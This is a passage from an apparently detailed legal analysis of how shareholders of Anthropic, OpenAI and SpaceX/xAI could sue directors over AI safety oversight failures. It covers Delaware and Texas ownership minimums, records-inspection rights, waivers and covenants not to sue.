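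The $30 billion figure is somewhat too high because Section 367 counts only outstanding shares. According to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026), the $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted value, so it also includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example when employees exercise options.

While Anthropic was private, only the 2% test applied. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion. It would have taken 19,300 employees with $1 million of stock each to reach that minimum. Amazon and Google were probably among the few holders that could have met the test alone. Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4%, although part of Amazon's came from notes that turned into shares only at the listing. No venture investor held more than 5%, but some may have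 held more than 2%.

OpenAI is still private, so the 2% test applies to it. The funding round it closed in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so the minimum holding is worth about $17 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December, the minimum would be $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft still hold far more than 2%, even after later rounds diluted their stakes. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, held about 11% at the end of 2025. Nvidia committed $30 billion to the March round, enough to buy about 3.5% at the round's valuation. Smaller investors and employees would have to combine their holdings to reach 2%.

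The 2% minimum in Section 367 is based on the number of shares rather than votes, so the Class F share held by Anthropic's founders adds almost nothing towards it. They can, however, count their ordinary shares.

The plaintiffs have to meet the minimum only on the day they sue. Their case continues even if the stock price halves the following week. The continuous ownership rule still requires them to keep some stock until the case ends, and section 367 expressly leaves the other conditions for derivative suits in force.

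### Whether the minimum applies to oversight claims

A small shareholder of Anthropic or OpenAI could bring an oversight claim only if the claim did not count as an "action to enforce the balancing requirement" in section 365(a). Section 365(a) sets out the balancing duty and does not mention monitoring systems or warnings.

The duty of oversight comes instead from court decisions about directors' loyalty and good faith. It dates from 1996, 17 years before Delaware created public benefit corporations. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware's corporation law applies to these companies except where their own subchapter imposes additional or different requirements. Blue Bell's directors owed no balancing duty, but the court still let a shareholder sue them for ignoring a danger to customers.

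Section 367's history also supports a narrow reading. The 2019 version, *Derivative suits* in the Delaware Code, covered only derivative suits, so a small shareholder could try a direct one. In 2020 Delaware's legislature extended the minimum to every type of action, but only for suits that enforce section 365(a), although it could have covered all claims against these companies' directors.

Defendants could argue that section 365(a) governs how the board manages the company's whole "business and affairs", which covers nearly everything a board does. Because Delaware judges look at the substance of a claim and not just its label, they might then treat a complaint that Anthropic's directors ignored a danger to the public as a complaint that they gave the public's interests too little weight. A plaintiff without $2 million of stock would therefore be better off pleading that the directors knowingly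 failed to monitor a central risk and that this harmed the company. A complaint mainly about the interests of humanity would invite an objection under section 367.

The narrow reading seems better, and the choice of reading affects more than the required shareholding, because directors have much stronger defences to a balancing claim. If a decision involves balancing, section 365(b) treats the directors as having met their duties if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. This would protect directors who read a safety warning, weighed it and released the model anyway, but it should not protect directors who knowingly left the warning unread, since they made no decision about it.

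Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in deciding whether directors are exempt from damages, unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. If the charter contains the usual exemption, a successful balancing suit will therefore rarely lead to damages, though it could lead to a court order that changes what the company does. In the earlier calculation, R (the amount the company recovers) would be close to zero, and a law firm could earn a fee only by persuading the court that the change was valuable enough to justify one.

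A failure to balance is also hard to prove. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought that Anthropic had wide leeway in measuring the benefit it provides. Much of this leeway comes from section 366. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement assessing how well it has promoted its stated purpose, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring success. A stockholder could use the statement as evidence if the company missed its own targets, but cautious directors can set targets that are easy to meet.

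### Texas Senate Bill 29 and the Southwest Airlines case

Senate Bill 29, which took effect in Texas on 14 May 2025, lets companies set a minimum shareholding for all derivative suits, including oversight claims. According to the law firm Sidley, this option is open to listed companies and to companies with more than 500 shareholders that opt in. The minimum can be up to 3% of the common stock. Shareholders can reach it by suing together, but there is no alternative dollar threshold like Delaware's $2 million. Tesla, which Musk also runs, adopted the full 3% within days.

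Southwest Airlines adopted a minimum almost as quickly, and it led to the first court challenge to the law, *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*. The plaintiff, Vladimir Gusinsky, owned 100 shares. In April 2025 he sent Southwest's board a written demand objecting to one of its decisions, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). Texas law then required him to wait 90 days before suing.

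Senate Bill 29 took effect while Gusinsky was waiting for the board's answer to his demand, and two days later the board amended Southwest's bylaws to require a minimum shareholding. The board relied on the new bylaw when it rejected his demand in late June, according to the National Law Review. He sued in federal court on 10 July. Southwest had about 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026), so a 3% holding would have been about 14.7 million shares.

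On 17 March 2026, Judge Ed Kinkeade of the Northern District of Texas dismissed the suit with prejudice, so Gusinsky cannot file it again. Gusinsky had argued that the new rule should not apply to a dispute already under way. According to Foley's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law*, the judge held that a derivative proceeding begins with the complaint, not the demand letter. He also rejected arguments that the minimum was unreasonable and that it involved a breach of fiduciary duty.

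The decision on timing gives Texas boards a considerable advantage. Under Kinkeade's reasoning, a board can use the 90-day wait to adopt an ownership minimum that the shareholder cannot meet. Delaware plaintiffs who plead futility sue without warning the board first.

DLA Piper's *Federal court upholds law allowing Texas companies to set minimum ownership requirement* (2026) describes the ruling as one of the first to apply the minimum. Texas state courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of Texas law. But the legislature expressly authorised a minimum of up to 3%, so a state judge would have little room to disagree, especially if the company adopted its minimum before the dispute began.

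### SpaceX's bylaws

The 3% minimum shareholding in SpaceX's bylaws is roughly $53 billion of stock at the company's offering value of about $1.77 trillion. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) puts SpaceX's value on 18 November at about $1.9 trillion, which raises the minimum to $57 billion.

Buyers of about 70% of the stock in the $75 billion offering would have to join together to bring a derivative suit, unless an existing large shareholder joined them. Law firms form groups of plaintiffs for shareholder suits, but these groups are usually a handful of pension funds.

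SpaceX's bylaws also send shareholders' claims to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback. The court opened in September 2024, so it has had little time to build up decisions on directors' duties, whereas the Delaware Court of Chancery has sat since 1792. The governor appoints the Texas court's judges for two-year terms, while Chancery judges serve for 12 years. Arbitration is usually confidential and creates no precedent, so an arbitrator's ruling against SpaceX's directors would give other AI companies' boards little guidance.

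SpaceX's shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. The jury waiver matters less, because the Court of Chancery has no juries either. The class-action waiver does not directly affect derivative suits, but it weakens the main alternative to them.

If a disaster involving Grok caused SpaceX's stock to fall, investors might claim that the company had misled them about its safety practices. Someone who lost $10,000 cannot afford to sue alone, so investors normally bring such claims as a class action, which lets one law firm spread its costs over thousands of them. Investors could argue that the waiver conflicts with federal securities law, which voids agreements to give up its protections. They would get little help from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which announced in September 2025 that it would no longer delay clearing a company's listing papers because of a mandatory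 arbitration clause.

### The case for and against minimum holdings

Business groups support minimum holdings as a defence against nuisance suits. In the Southwest case, the *Brief Amici Curiae of Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, which the Texas Association of Business joined, asked the court to dismiss Gusinsky's claims. If Gusinsky had recovered $100 million for Southwest, his 100 shares would have gained about $20 in value. With so little at stake, a plaintiff has no financial reason to care whether a suit costs the company more than it brings in, and the lawyers make the real decisions. A shareholder with 3% would bear 3% of any cost to the company, so it has a reason to refuse a weak case.

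A second reason for the Texas law is competition with Delaware for incorporations, which has little to do with the quality of suits. Foley reports that Kinkeade called the public interest behind the law strong. Kinkeade also quoted with approval a legislative analysis that presented it as a step towards making Texas the "corporate law capital of America". A company moves only if its board or controlling shareholder wants to. They are also the people a derivative suit would target, so the competition gives states a reason to protect them whether or not it benefits other shareholders.

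The main objection to a percentage minimum is that its dollar value grows with the company. At a company worth $1 billion, a 3% stake is $30 million, which many pension funds could hold. At SpaceX, 3% was worth almost 1,800 times as much. The cost of fighting a nuisance suit rises much more slowly, and a company of SpaceX's size can bear it far more easily than a small one. The rule therefore gives the strongest protection to directors of the largest companies, which need it least and whose failures may do the most damage.

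A high minimum also leaves the right to sue with shareholders who are unlikely to use it. In the illustrative suit from earlier, a 3% owner would expect to gain $1.2 million after the lawyers' share, or about 0.002% of a $53 billion holding. An owner that large is likely to be a founder, a business partner or a very big fund manager, and any of them could easily lose more than $1.2 million by falling out with management. The minimum excludes ordinary pension funds that have no relationship with the company to protect.

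Delaware's $2 million threshold for balancing claims is a less drastic way to screen plaintiffs. It would have stopped Gusinsky, whose shares were worth a few thousand dollars, but an average public pension fund could meet it at Anthropic. But even a modest minimum may discourage suits. German shareholders need 1% of the company or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, which may be one of several reasons why Gelter found few German suits.

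Texas already has other ways to stop weak suits. Courts enforce the demand requirement, and they must dismiss a case if independent and disinterested directors decide in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that continuing it would not serve the company's interests. The nuisance argument may justify adding some minimum shareholding to these rules, but not one of $53 billion.

### Anthropic's charter and voting control

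Anthropic cannot adopt all of SpaceX's terms while it remains a Delaware company. Delaware lets a company's charter or bylaws require shareholders to bring claims about directors' duties in the state's own courts, but section 115 of its corporation law forbids either document from barring such claims there. Anthropic therefore cannot use its charter to force an oversight claim into arbitration. A Texas-style minimum shareholding would probably also fail under section 115, because it would prevent most shareholders from suing in any court. Delaware also forbids charter terms that make shareholders pay the company's legal costs in these cases.

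Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's listing papers include an indemnification contract, under which a company promises to cover its directors' legal costs. In a derivative suit, Delaware allows a company to pay directors' legal expenses but generally not damages they owe to the company, since the company would be paying those damages to itself. Directors rely on insurance to cover such damages. The company's wealth can therefore finance a long defence without increasing the amount a plaintiff can recover.

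The founders' company controls the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of those seats requires additional approval. Anthropic warned investors that voting shareholders might struggle to replace directors and managers, as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* noted.

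In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely and could overrule the trust if employees voted with them.

The split board also affects the demand requirement. To show futility, a plaintiff would have to disqualify four of the seven directors, and so at least one whom the trust elected. A judge may regard directors chosen by the trustees as more independent than those chosen by the founders. This would be less of an obstacle if the whole board had knowingly ignored a grave safety warning, because all seven directors might then face liability.

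Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which let such companies operate without a majority of independent directors. If Anthropic used that exemption, a plaintiff might find it easier to show that a demand on the board would be futile.

Shareholders who have given up their votes may still be able to sue. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds irrevocable proxies that let him vote the shares of two charities. The charities presumably still own the stock and have standing to sue over wrongs that occurred while they held it. Employees, by contrast, forfeit their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, so those who own no other class would also lose any derivative claim.

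### The effect of listing at each company

The minimum holdings differ widely by company and by type of claim.

| | Oversight claim | Balancing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before its listing | One share | 2%, or about $19.3 billion in May 2026 |
| Anthropic since its listing | One share | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 |
| OpenAI | One share | 2%, or about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation |
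| SpaceX, including xAI | 3%, or about $53 billion at the offering value | None available, because SpaceX is not a public benefit corporation |

SpaceX's listing brought in many shareholders who have no other tie to the company, but hardly any of them can sue on its behalf. xAI's earlier investors are probably worse off than they were before the merger, because Nevada law sets no minimum shareholding for derivative suits against a Nevada company's directors. They can now sell their shares freely, but they cannot sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf unless they assemble a group holding 3% of the shares.

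Anthropic's listing created potential plaintiffs, since anyone who bought a share in the offering can bring an oversight claim over a failure that occurs while they own it. Many can also bring a balancing claim, which requires a holding of at least $2 million. Anthropic sold enough Class A shares to the public for more than 46,000 holdings of that size. A $10 billion pension fund would reach the minimum by investing 0.02% of its assets in the stock.

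The listing also gave plaintiffs' lawyers a public stock price to watch. They often look for clients after a sharp fall, when a company's troubles become public and investors have lost money. A private company's valuation may change only at the next funding round, so its shareholders get no comparable signal.

Anthropic's listing makes it easier to bring balancing claims over decisions the board made while the company was private, because section 367 measures the plaintiff's holding on the day of the suit, not the day of the wrong. An employee who owned $2 million of stock throughout 2026 could not have met the 2% test alone in October but could meet the dollar test from 19 November, even for a suit over something the board did in the spring. The contemporaneous ownership rule limits such suits to people who held stock at the time of the wrong, such as employees and early investors.

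Some of these insiders hold far more than the minimum. According to the SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, exercised options on 830,000 shares on 27 November and sold the same number that day at about $90 to $92 each. The sale, worth around $75 million, was more than 37 times the minimum for a balancing claim. He reported holding about two million shares afterwards, including some stock units. An executive is an unlikely plaintiff, but the filing indicates how much stock long-serving staff may own.

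**OpenAI** is still private, and only its largest shareholders could bring a balancing claim alone. If it lists in the first half of 2027 as a Delaware public benefit corporation, the minimum shareholding for a balancing claim will fall from billions of dollars to $2 million on the first day of trading. Employees who already own that much stock could then bring claims over the years when the company was private, as at Anthropic.

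That outcome depends on OpenAI remaining in Delaware. If it reincorporated in Texas and adopted the highest minimum shareholding that Senate Bill 29 allows, a shareholder would need $37.5 billion of stock at a $1.25 trillion valuation to bring any derivative suit.

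## Access to company records and contracts that waive the right to inspect or sue

A stockholder with standing and enough shares still needs specific facts about what the directors knew, and has to find them before being able to demand documents through the suit. News that a company's AI model caused a disaster doesn't show that its directors ignored a warning. Without board papers, most complaints can only argue that the directors must have known, and judges usually dismiss those complaints.

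Board minutes can supply the missing facts. They might show that safety staff reported a danger in March and that the directors never discussed it again. Gaps can be just as useful, as in *Marchand*, where the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court has repeatedly urged plaintiffs to inspect a company's records before suing, according to Norman's *Books and Records Litigation*, and a request for records is now a common first step towards a derivative suit.

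### From the demand to the documents

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder demand, in writing and under oath, to inspect a company's books and records. To see anything beyond the list of stockholders, the stockholder must make the demand in good faith and for a proper purpose, and must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. The records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. The court decides after a short trial, often on a paper record alone.

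Judges enforce the formalities strictly. In *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, a former consultant to a private healthcare company sent it four demands to inspect its records in 2025, and a magistrate, Mitchell (2026), rejected the first three. Two arrived before Keesling owned any stock, and the third was not under oath. He had exercised options in April, but the board did not issue the shares until the end of September, and he had no right to inspect records in between. Staff at an AI developer who hold only options or unvested stock units are in the same position. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a similar outcome at FloSports, a sports streaming company, whose stockholders made three demands and lost on procedural grounds.

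A proper purpose is one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing one's shares qualifies and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, which helps at a private company, whose shares have no market price. But the records relevant to valuation are mostly financial. A stockholder who wants to see what the board heard about a dangerous model would normally have to say that the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing.

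For that purpose, the stockholder must show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, meaning some evidence from which the court can infer that wrongdoing may have occurred. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. In *Peneff Holdings LLC v. Nurture Life, Inc*, another magistrate, David (2024), found that evidence about a startup's payment to one of its founders met this burden. The company had used $200,000 from a funding round to pay her and authorised up to $1 million more, at a time when it may have owed its suppliers millions.

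In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court made the burden easier to meet with press reports. Rhode Island's treasurer had demanded records from the media company Paramount Global on behalf of the state pension system. According to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026), sufficiently reliable hearsay can establish a credible basis. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* notes that this can include reporting based on confidential sources. The court also allowed evidence that emerges after the demand, but only in exceptional circumstances. Rosenello and Brown report that the justices split 3–2 on this point.

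The ruling matters for AI developers because their staff often speak to reporters anonymously. A detailed article reporting that directors had received a particular safety warning and did not act on it could support a demand to inspect records. A post about AI's dangers in general, like Jacob Coxon's, would be much weaker evidence.

### What Senate Bill 21 removed

Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 on 25 March 2025. In *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, the magistrate Wright (2025) described the bill's changes to section 220 as the most sweeping in at least a generation. The old statute did not define "books and records", so courts could order a company to hand over emails if its formal board papers did not serve the stockholder's purpose (Mondaq, *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records*, 2025). Some of these inspections came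 close to the full exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025).

The amended statute has a closed list of nine categories. JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* includes these among them:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions
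- materials provided to the board or its committees in connection with those actions
- annual financial statements for the previous three years
- certain agreements with stockholders
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

The court can go beyond the list in only two situations (Goodwin, 2025). If the company has no minutes, annual financial statements or certain other formal records, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. For anything else, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. That is a much higher standard than a credible basis, and the stockholder has to meet it without having seen the records.

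The second item on the list covers materials provided in connection with actions the board took, but oversight claims are often about boards that took no action. Suppose an AI developer's safety team sent the directors a report on a dangerous model and the directors never discussed it. The company could argue that the report is not on the list. The stockholder could reply that receiving a report at a meeting is itself board business, and the minutes might at least show that the report existed. If that argument failed, the stockholder would need to prove a compelling need. The functional-equivalent rule wouldn't help, because it does not cover missing board materials.

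Under the new list, the magistrate in Keesling's case ordered the company to produce minutes, written consents, papers given to its sole director, three years of financial statements and its list of shareholdings. She refused access to emails, text messages and investor communications that had not gone to the board. Robert Moran, the former chief executive of the events platform Unation, won nearly everything he asked for. But the court accepted his well-pleaded allegations as true because Unation had failed to defend the case, which an AI developer with a trillion-dollar valuation is unlikely to do.

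An inspection can also hurt the stockholder's case. According to the bill's official synopsis, which Delaware Litigation reproduces, any later complaint is treated as including the information in the records the company produced. If the minutes record a serious discussion of the danger, the directors can cite them when asking the judge to dismiss the suit. Companies therefore have good reason to keep careful minutes, and the people who write them know that stockholders may read them.

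### The Trade Desk ruling

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada in November 2024. Richard Scarantino, a stockholder, had demanded to see the records in October because he suspected that the move was meant to entrench the co-founder's voting control. The company gave him 521 pages of minutes, meeting materials and director questionnaires. He also wanted the directors' emails, arguing that the minutes were vague and the board's stated reasons were a pretext.

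In *Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, Court of Chancery judge Will (2025) refused a stockholder's request for emails. The minutes explained what the board had discussed, what it had decided and why, and they did not need to be transcripts. She would have considered emails if the board had neglected formalities or conducted its formal business by email, but Scarantino could point only to a five-year-old email from the co-founder about another subject. Disbelieving the board's reasons was not enough, because any stockholder could then obtain emails by calling those reasons a pretext.

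On 26 June 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her decision and adopted her reasons in a brief order, *Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (Traynor, 2026). The ruling does not interpret Senate Bill 21, because Scarantino made his demand before 17 February 2025 and the older, more generous version of section 220 applied, as Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) notes. Even under the old law, a board that kept good minutes could thus keep its emails from being inspected, and stockholders who make demands today have a harder task.

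Under these rules, stockholders of an AI developer cannot see most of its internal safety debate. Engineers may warn their managers for months on the company's chat system, but a stockholder will normally see the warnings only if someone put them in a board paper. This is less of a problem for the second form of oversight claim, which depends on what the directors themselves knew. But if executives kept the warnings from the board, the plaintiff would have to argue, under the first form, that there was no system for bringing such warnings to the directors. The best evidence would be the engineers' messages, which the plaintiff normally could not inspect.

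People who bought Anthropic shares in November may be able to see records from before their purchase. In *Saito v. McKesson HBOC* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder's purchase date does not automatically limit an inspection to later documents. A November buyer who suspected that directors were still ignoring a warning from July could ask for the July minutes to investigate the continuing failure. The contemporaneous ownership rule would still prevent that buyer from suing over what the directors did in July.

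Section 220 does not apply to xAI or SpaceX. Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, generally lets only holders of at least 15% of a company's shares inspect its financial records. Texas lets shareholders inspect SpaceX's records if they have owned shares for six months or hold 5% of the company, but Senate Bill 29 excluded emails and text messages unless they carry out a corporate action. Investors who bought in the June listing will meet the six-month requirement on 12 December 2026. Few of them could use what they found in a derivative suit, because of the 3% ownership minimum for such suits.

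### What companies disclose without a demand

A listed company must publish much that a private one can keep confidential. It files audited annual accounts, quarterly reports and a description of the main risks to its business. It must also report certain events quickly, such as a cybersecurity incident, which it must disclose within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That rule could cover the theft of a valuable AI model. The statement it sends out before its annual meeting must describe the board's role in overseeing risk.

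That description can help a plaintiff. If Anthropic says that a particular committee reviews the safety of its models, a stockholder knows whose minutes to request. If the company does not name anyone responsible, that may help show that no monitoring system exists.

Private companies have no general duty to publish their records. Federal law requires a company to start public reporting once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the wealth or expertise tests for private investing. But people who received their shares as employee pay do not count, so a company can have thousands of employee stockholders without having to report.

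Staff who are paid in stock may receive some financial information under Rule 701 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which lets private companies issue that stock without registering it with the SEC. If a company sells more than $10 million of stock under the rule in 12 months, it must give the recipients a summary of the plan, information about the risks of the investment and financial statements no more than 180 days old. Ten grants of $1 million each reach that amount, so any large AI developer relying on the rule would easily exceed it. In 2018 the SEC fined Credit Karma, a personal finance company, $160,000 for failing to give its staff these disclosures.

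The timing limits how useful Rule 701 is to a potential plaintiff. The company must give staff the information a reasonable time before the sale, which means before an employee exercises an option or before the company grants a stock unit. Someone who already owns shares and receives no new ones has no right to updates under the rule. Companies can also put the documents on a secure website and require readers to keep them confidential.

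| Information | Listed company | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Public | Staff under Rule 701; large investors by contract; other stockholders through inspection |
| Main business risks | Public | Staff under Rule 701 |
| Board's role in overseeing risk | Public | No general duty to disclose |
| Board minutes | Inspection only | Inspection only |

A listing therefore gives stockholders more material for the demand, but they still need an inspection to see the minutes.

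Large investors in private companies usually negotiate better access. At Nurture Life, the children's meal company, anyone holding at least 353,008 shares was entitled to regular financial information and could examine the books. One such investor, Peneff Holdings, had the same owners as a transport company that started an arbitration and a lawsuit against Nurture Life in late 2023. After those actions began, Nurture Life amended the agreement in December 2023 so that an investor lost these rights if it or an affiliate took formal legal action against the company. It then stopped sending Peneff quarterly reports. Losing such reports would be part of r, the cost of retaliation in the earlier financial condition for suing.

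David held that Peneff could still use section 220, because the amended agreement ended only its contractual rights and did not mention the statute.

### Waivers of inspection rights

Many startups do mention section 220 in their contracts. JUUL Labs, an e-cigarette company, gave its employee Daniel Grove options on 20,000 shares. He electronically signed a standard form to accept them and signed another when he exercised 5,000. In both, he waived his rights under section 220 until the company sold stock to the public. He also promised never to bring a claim to enforce those rights or voluntarily help with one.

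JUUL was a Delaware company with its headquarters in San Francisco. California's inspection statute covers companies with their main office in the state, wherever they are incorporated. After leaving JUUL, Grove demanded its records under that statute in December 2019. In *JUUL Labs, Inc. v. Daniel Grove*, the Delaware judge Laster (2020) found that Grove's waivers covered only section 220 and so did not stop him from using Californian law. But the law of a company's state of incorporation governs its internal affairs, including inspection rights, so Grove could not use Californian law anyway and was left with section 220, which his waivers covered.

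Laster did not decide whether the waivers were valid because Grove had made no demand under Delaware law. Grove had also sued in California, where the Court of Appeal upheld an order pausing his case in 2022. Justia's *Grove v. Juul Labs, Inc* reports that the court gave the Delaware ruling full faith and credit, accepting it as binding. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so their California staff probably must rely on section 220 too.

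Since a 1926 decision, Delaware has not allowed companies to remove inspection rights through their charters. Private agreements are different because the stockholder actually consents to them. In *Manti* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court let investors waive another statutory right, the right to have a court value their shares in a merger. The court stressed that those investors were sophisticated, had lawyers and bargaining power, and received something valuable in return.

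In August 2026, the magistrate in Keesling's case applied that reasoning to an ordinary option agreement. The agreement had a section labeled as a waiver of statutory information rights, and she found its language clear. She still refused to enforce it because the company had not shown that Keesling gave up those rights knowingly and voluntarily. He had no lawyer, nobody negotiated the clause or discussed it with him, and he was unsure what equity he owned. He was an accomplished healthcare executive, but she did not treat that as experience as an investor.

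Most employees of AI developers could make a similar argument about a waiver in a standard stock agreement. But a magistrate's report is weak authority, and a senior executive who negotiated a pay package through a lawyer would have a harder case. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced a general release that barred an inspection suit by a stockholder who had negotiated the agreement with a lawyer's help (*Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corp*, 2026).

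Even an unenforceable waiver can discourage people from trying to inspect records or sue. World Class Health told Keesling that it expected to spend more than $300,000 defending a suit and offered to buy his entire stake for $200,000 if both sides released their claims. He refused and went to court without a lawyer, which few employees would do.

The law gives less protection to people who hold interests in LLCs, as OpenAI's staff and investors did before October 2025. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC* describes the Court of Chancery enforcing an inspection waiver in an LLC's operating agreement against sophisticated members. OpenAI could have put a similar waiver in its LLC agreement. A holder of profit units who was not a member might have had no statutory inspection right to waive.

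### Covenants not to sue

A covenant not to sue bars the claim itself. The leading Delaware decision concerns Fugue, a cloud security startup in which several venture funds had invested almost $39 million. By early 2021 it needed cash and had failed to find a buyer. The investor George Rich led a rescue that raised about $8 million, on condition that the main stockholders sign a voting agreement. The agreement included a drag-along right, which obliged them to support any sale of the company that met eight criteria. They also promised not to sue Rich or his associates over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

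Fugue found a buyer within months and sold for $120 million in February 2022. The funds sued anyway. They alleged that the directors had issued themselves cheap stock and options before the sale. They also said the sale ended stockholders' standing to bring derivative claims over those deals and paid stockholders nothing for the claims.

Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, applied two tests. A covenant must be limited to a specific kind of transaction, and the eight criteria limited this one. Enforcing it must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The funds were experienced investors who understood a clear written promise and could have refused it, and the company received new financing in return. The covenant passed both tests, but Laster held that no such covenant can protect people from liability for intentional harm. He let the claims continue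 because the facts alleged could support a finding that the directors had acted in bad faith.

He also doubted that courts would enforce similar terms in other settings, such as employee stock grants and agreements binding retail stockholders. He wrote that a broad waiver of all claims for breach of fiduciary duty "would be a non-starter".

Because a covenant not to sue cannot cover intentional harm, it should not block a well-pleaded oversight claim. Under Laster's approach, a covenant can bar claims for recklessness but not for a bad-faith breach of duty. Every oversight claim for damages has to show bad faith, so a covenant cannot bar it. A stockholder whose evidence showed only recklessness would lose even without a covenant.

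Delaware treats a director's knowing failure to do their duty as bad faith, even if the director intended no harm. Laster's reasoning covers bad-faith breaches in general, so it would apply to a board that ignored a warning about a dangerous model, even if the board hoped nothing would happen. A covenant not to bring oversight claims would also have trouble passing his first test, and would probably be too broad to be valid at all. Stockholders can describe a future sale in advance, but they cannot sensibly list the criteria for a future failure to monitor AI risk.

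This protection has weaknesses. Laster's decision comes from a trial court and concerned a sale in which the directors allegedly favoured themselves, not a failure of oversight. In an earlier Chancery case, *Altor Bioscience* (2019), the court enforced a much wider promise, partly because other stockholders remained free to sue. Two former directors had agreed, as part of settling a boardroom dispute, to refrain from almost all legal action against the company's people for five years. An AI company could try to get a similar promise from a departing executive in exchange for money or stock.

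Inspection waivers may be a more serious obstacle than covenants not to sue. No Delaware court has clearly applied the limit for intentional harm to inspection waivers, and a stockholder who cannot see the minutes may be unable to plead bad faith. Laster suggested in the Fugue case that if stockholders can give up a right to sue, they should also be able to give up the inspection right that helps them use it. The same logic could favour the stockholder, because if nobody can sign away a claim for bad faith, a waiver should not block an inspection meant to investigate one.

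### Evidence that AI developers use these terms

Startups commonly use both inspection waivers and covenants not to sue, but the evidence comes from companies other than frontier AI developers. JUUL's standard option forms included inspection waivers. Fugue's covenant not to sue followed a model voting agreement from the National Venture Capital Association, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Confirms Enforceability of NVCA Covenant Not to Sue* (2023). JD Supra's *Too Big to Waive* describes such covenants as increasingly common.

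| Term | Status at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
|---|---|
| Company consent for share transfers | Documented at OpenAI, and at Anthropic before its listing |
| Arbitration and class-action waiver | Documented in SpaceX's bylaws |
| Waiver of inspection rights | Common practice among startups; not established at any of the three |
| Covenant not to sue over a sale | Common practice in venture-backed companies; not established at any of the three |
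| Loss of information rights after suing | Documented at Nurture Life; not established at any of the three |

OpenAI's past use of nondisparagement clauses in exit agreements is also documented, but those restricted criticism of the company, not inspections or suits.

Any waiver like JUUL's in Anthropic's stock agreements ended with the public offering in November, and staff who own shares can now demand records under section 220. A similar waiver at OpenAI would still be in force and could last until the company lists. At xAI, a covenant like Fugue's would matter most for a direct suit over the terms of the SpaceX merger. Nevada courts would not have to follow Laster's limit for intentional harm, though they could find his reasoning persuasive.

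## Large investors: business partners and venture funds

While OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, large investors such as Microsoft and Amazon were the shareholders best able to sue over a failure of oversight. They could pay their own lawyers, and their contracts often gave them information that other shareholders would have had to demand. They also had the most to lose by suing, because many of them sold computing power or chips to the company whose directors they would have sued.

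### What the business partners own and what they sell

Microsoft has been OpenAI's main partner since 2019. It held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and the funding round that closed in March 2026 would have cut that to about 23% if Microsoft bought none of the new shares. In the restructuring, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to company accounts cited in Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). In the next quarter, $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total, came from OpenAI, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft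 may use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032.

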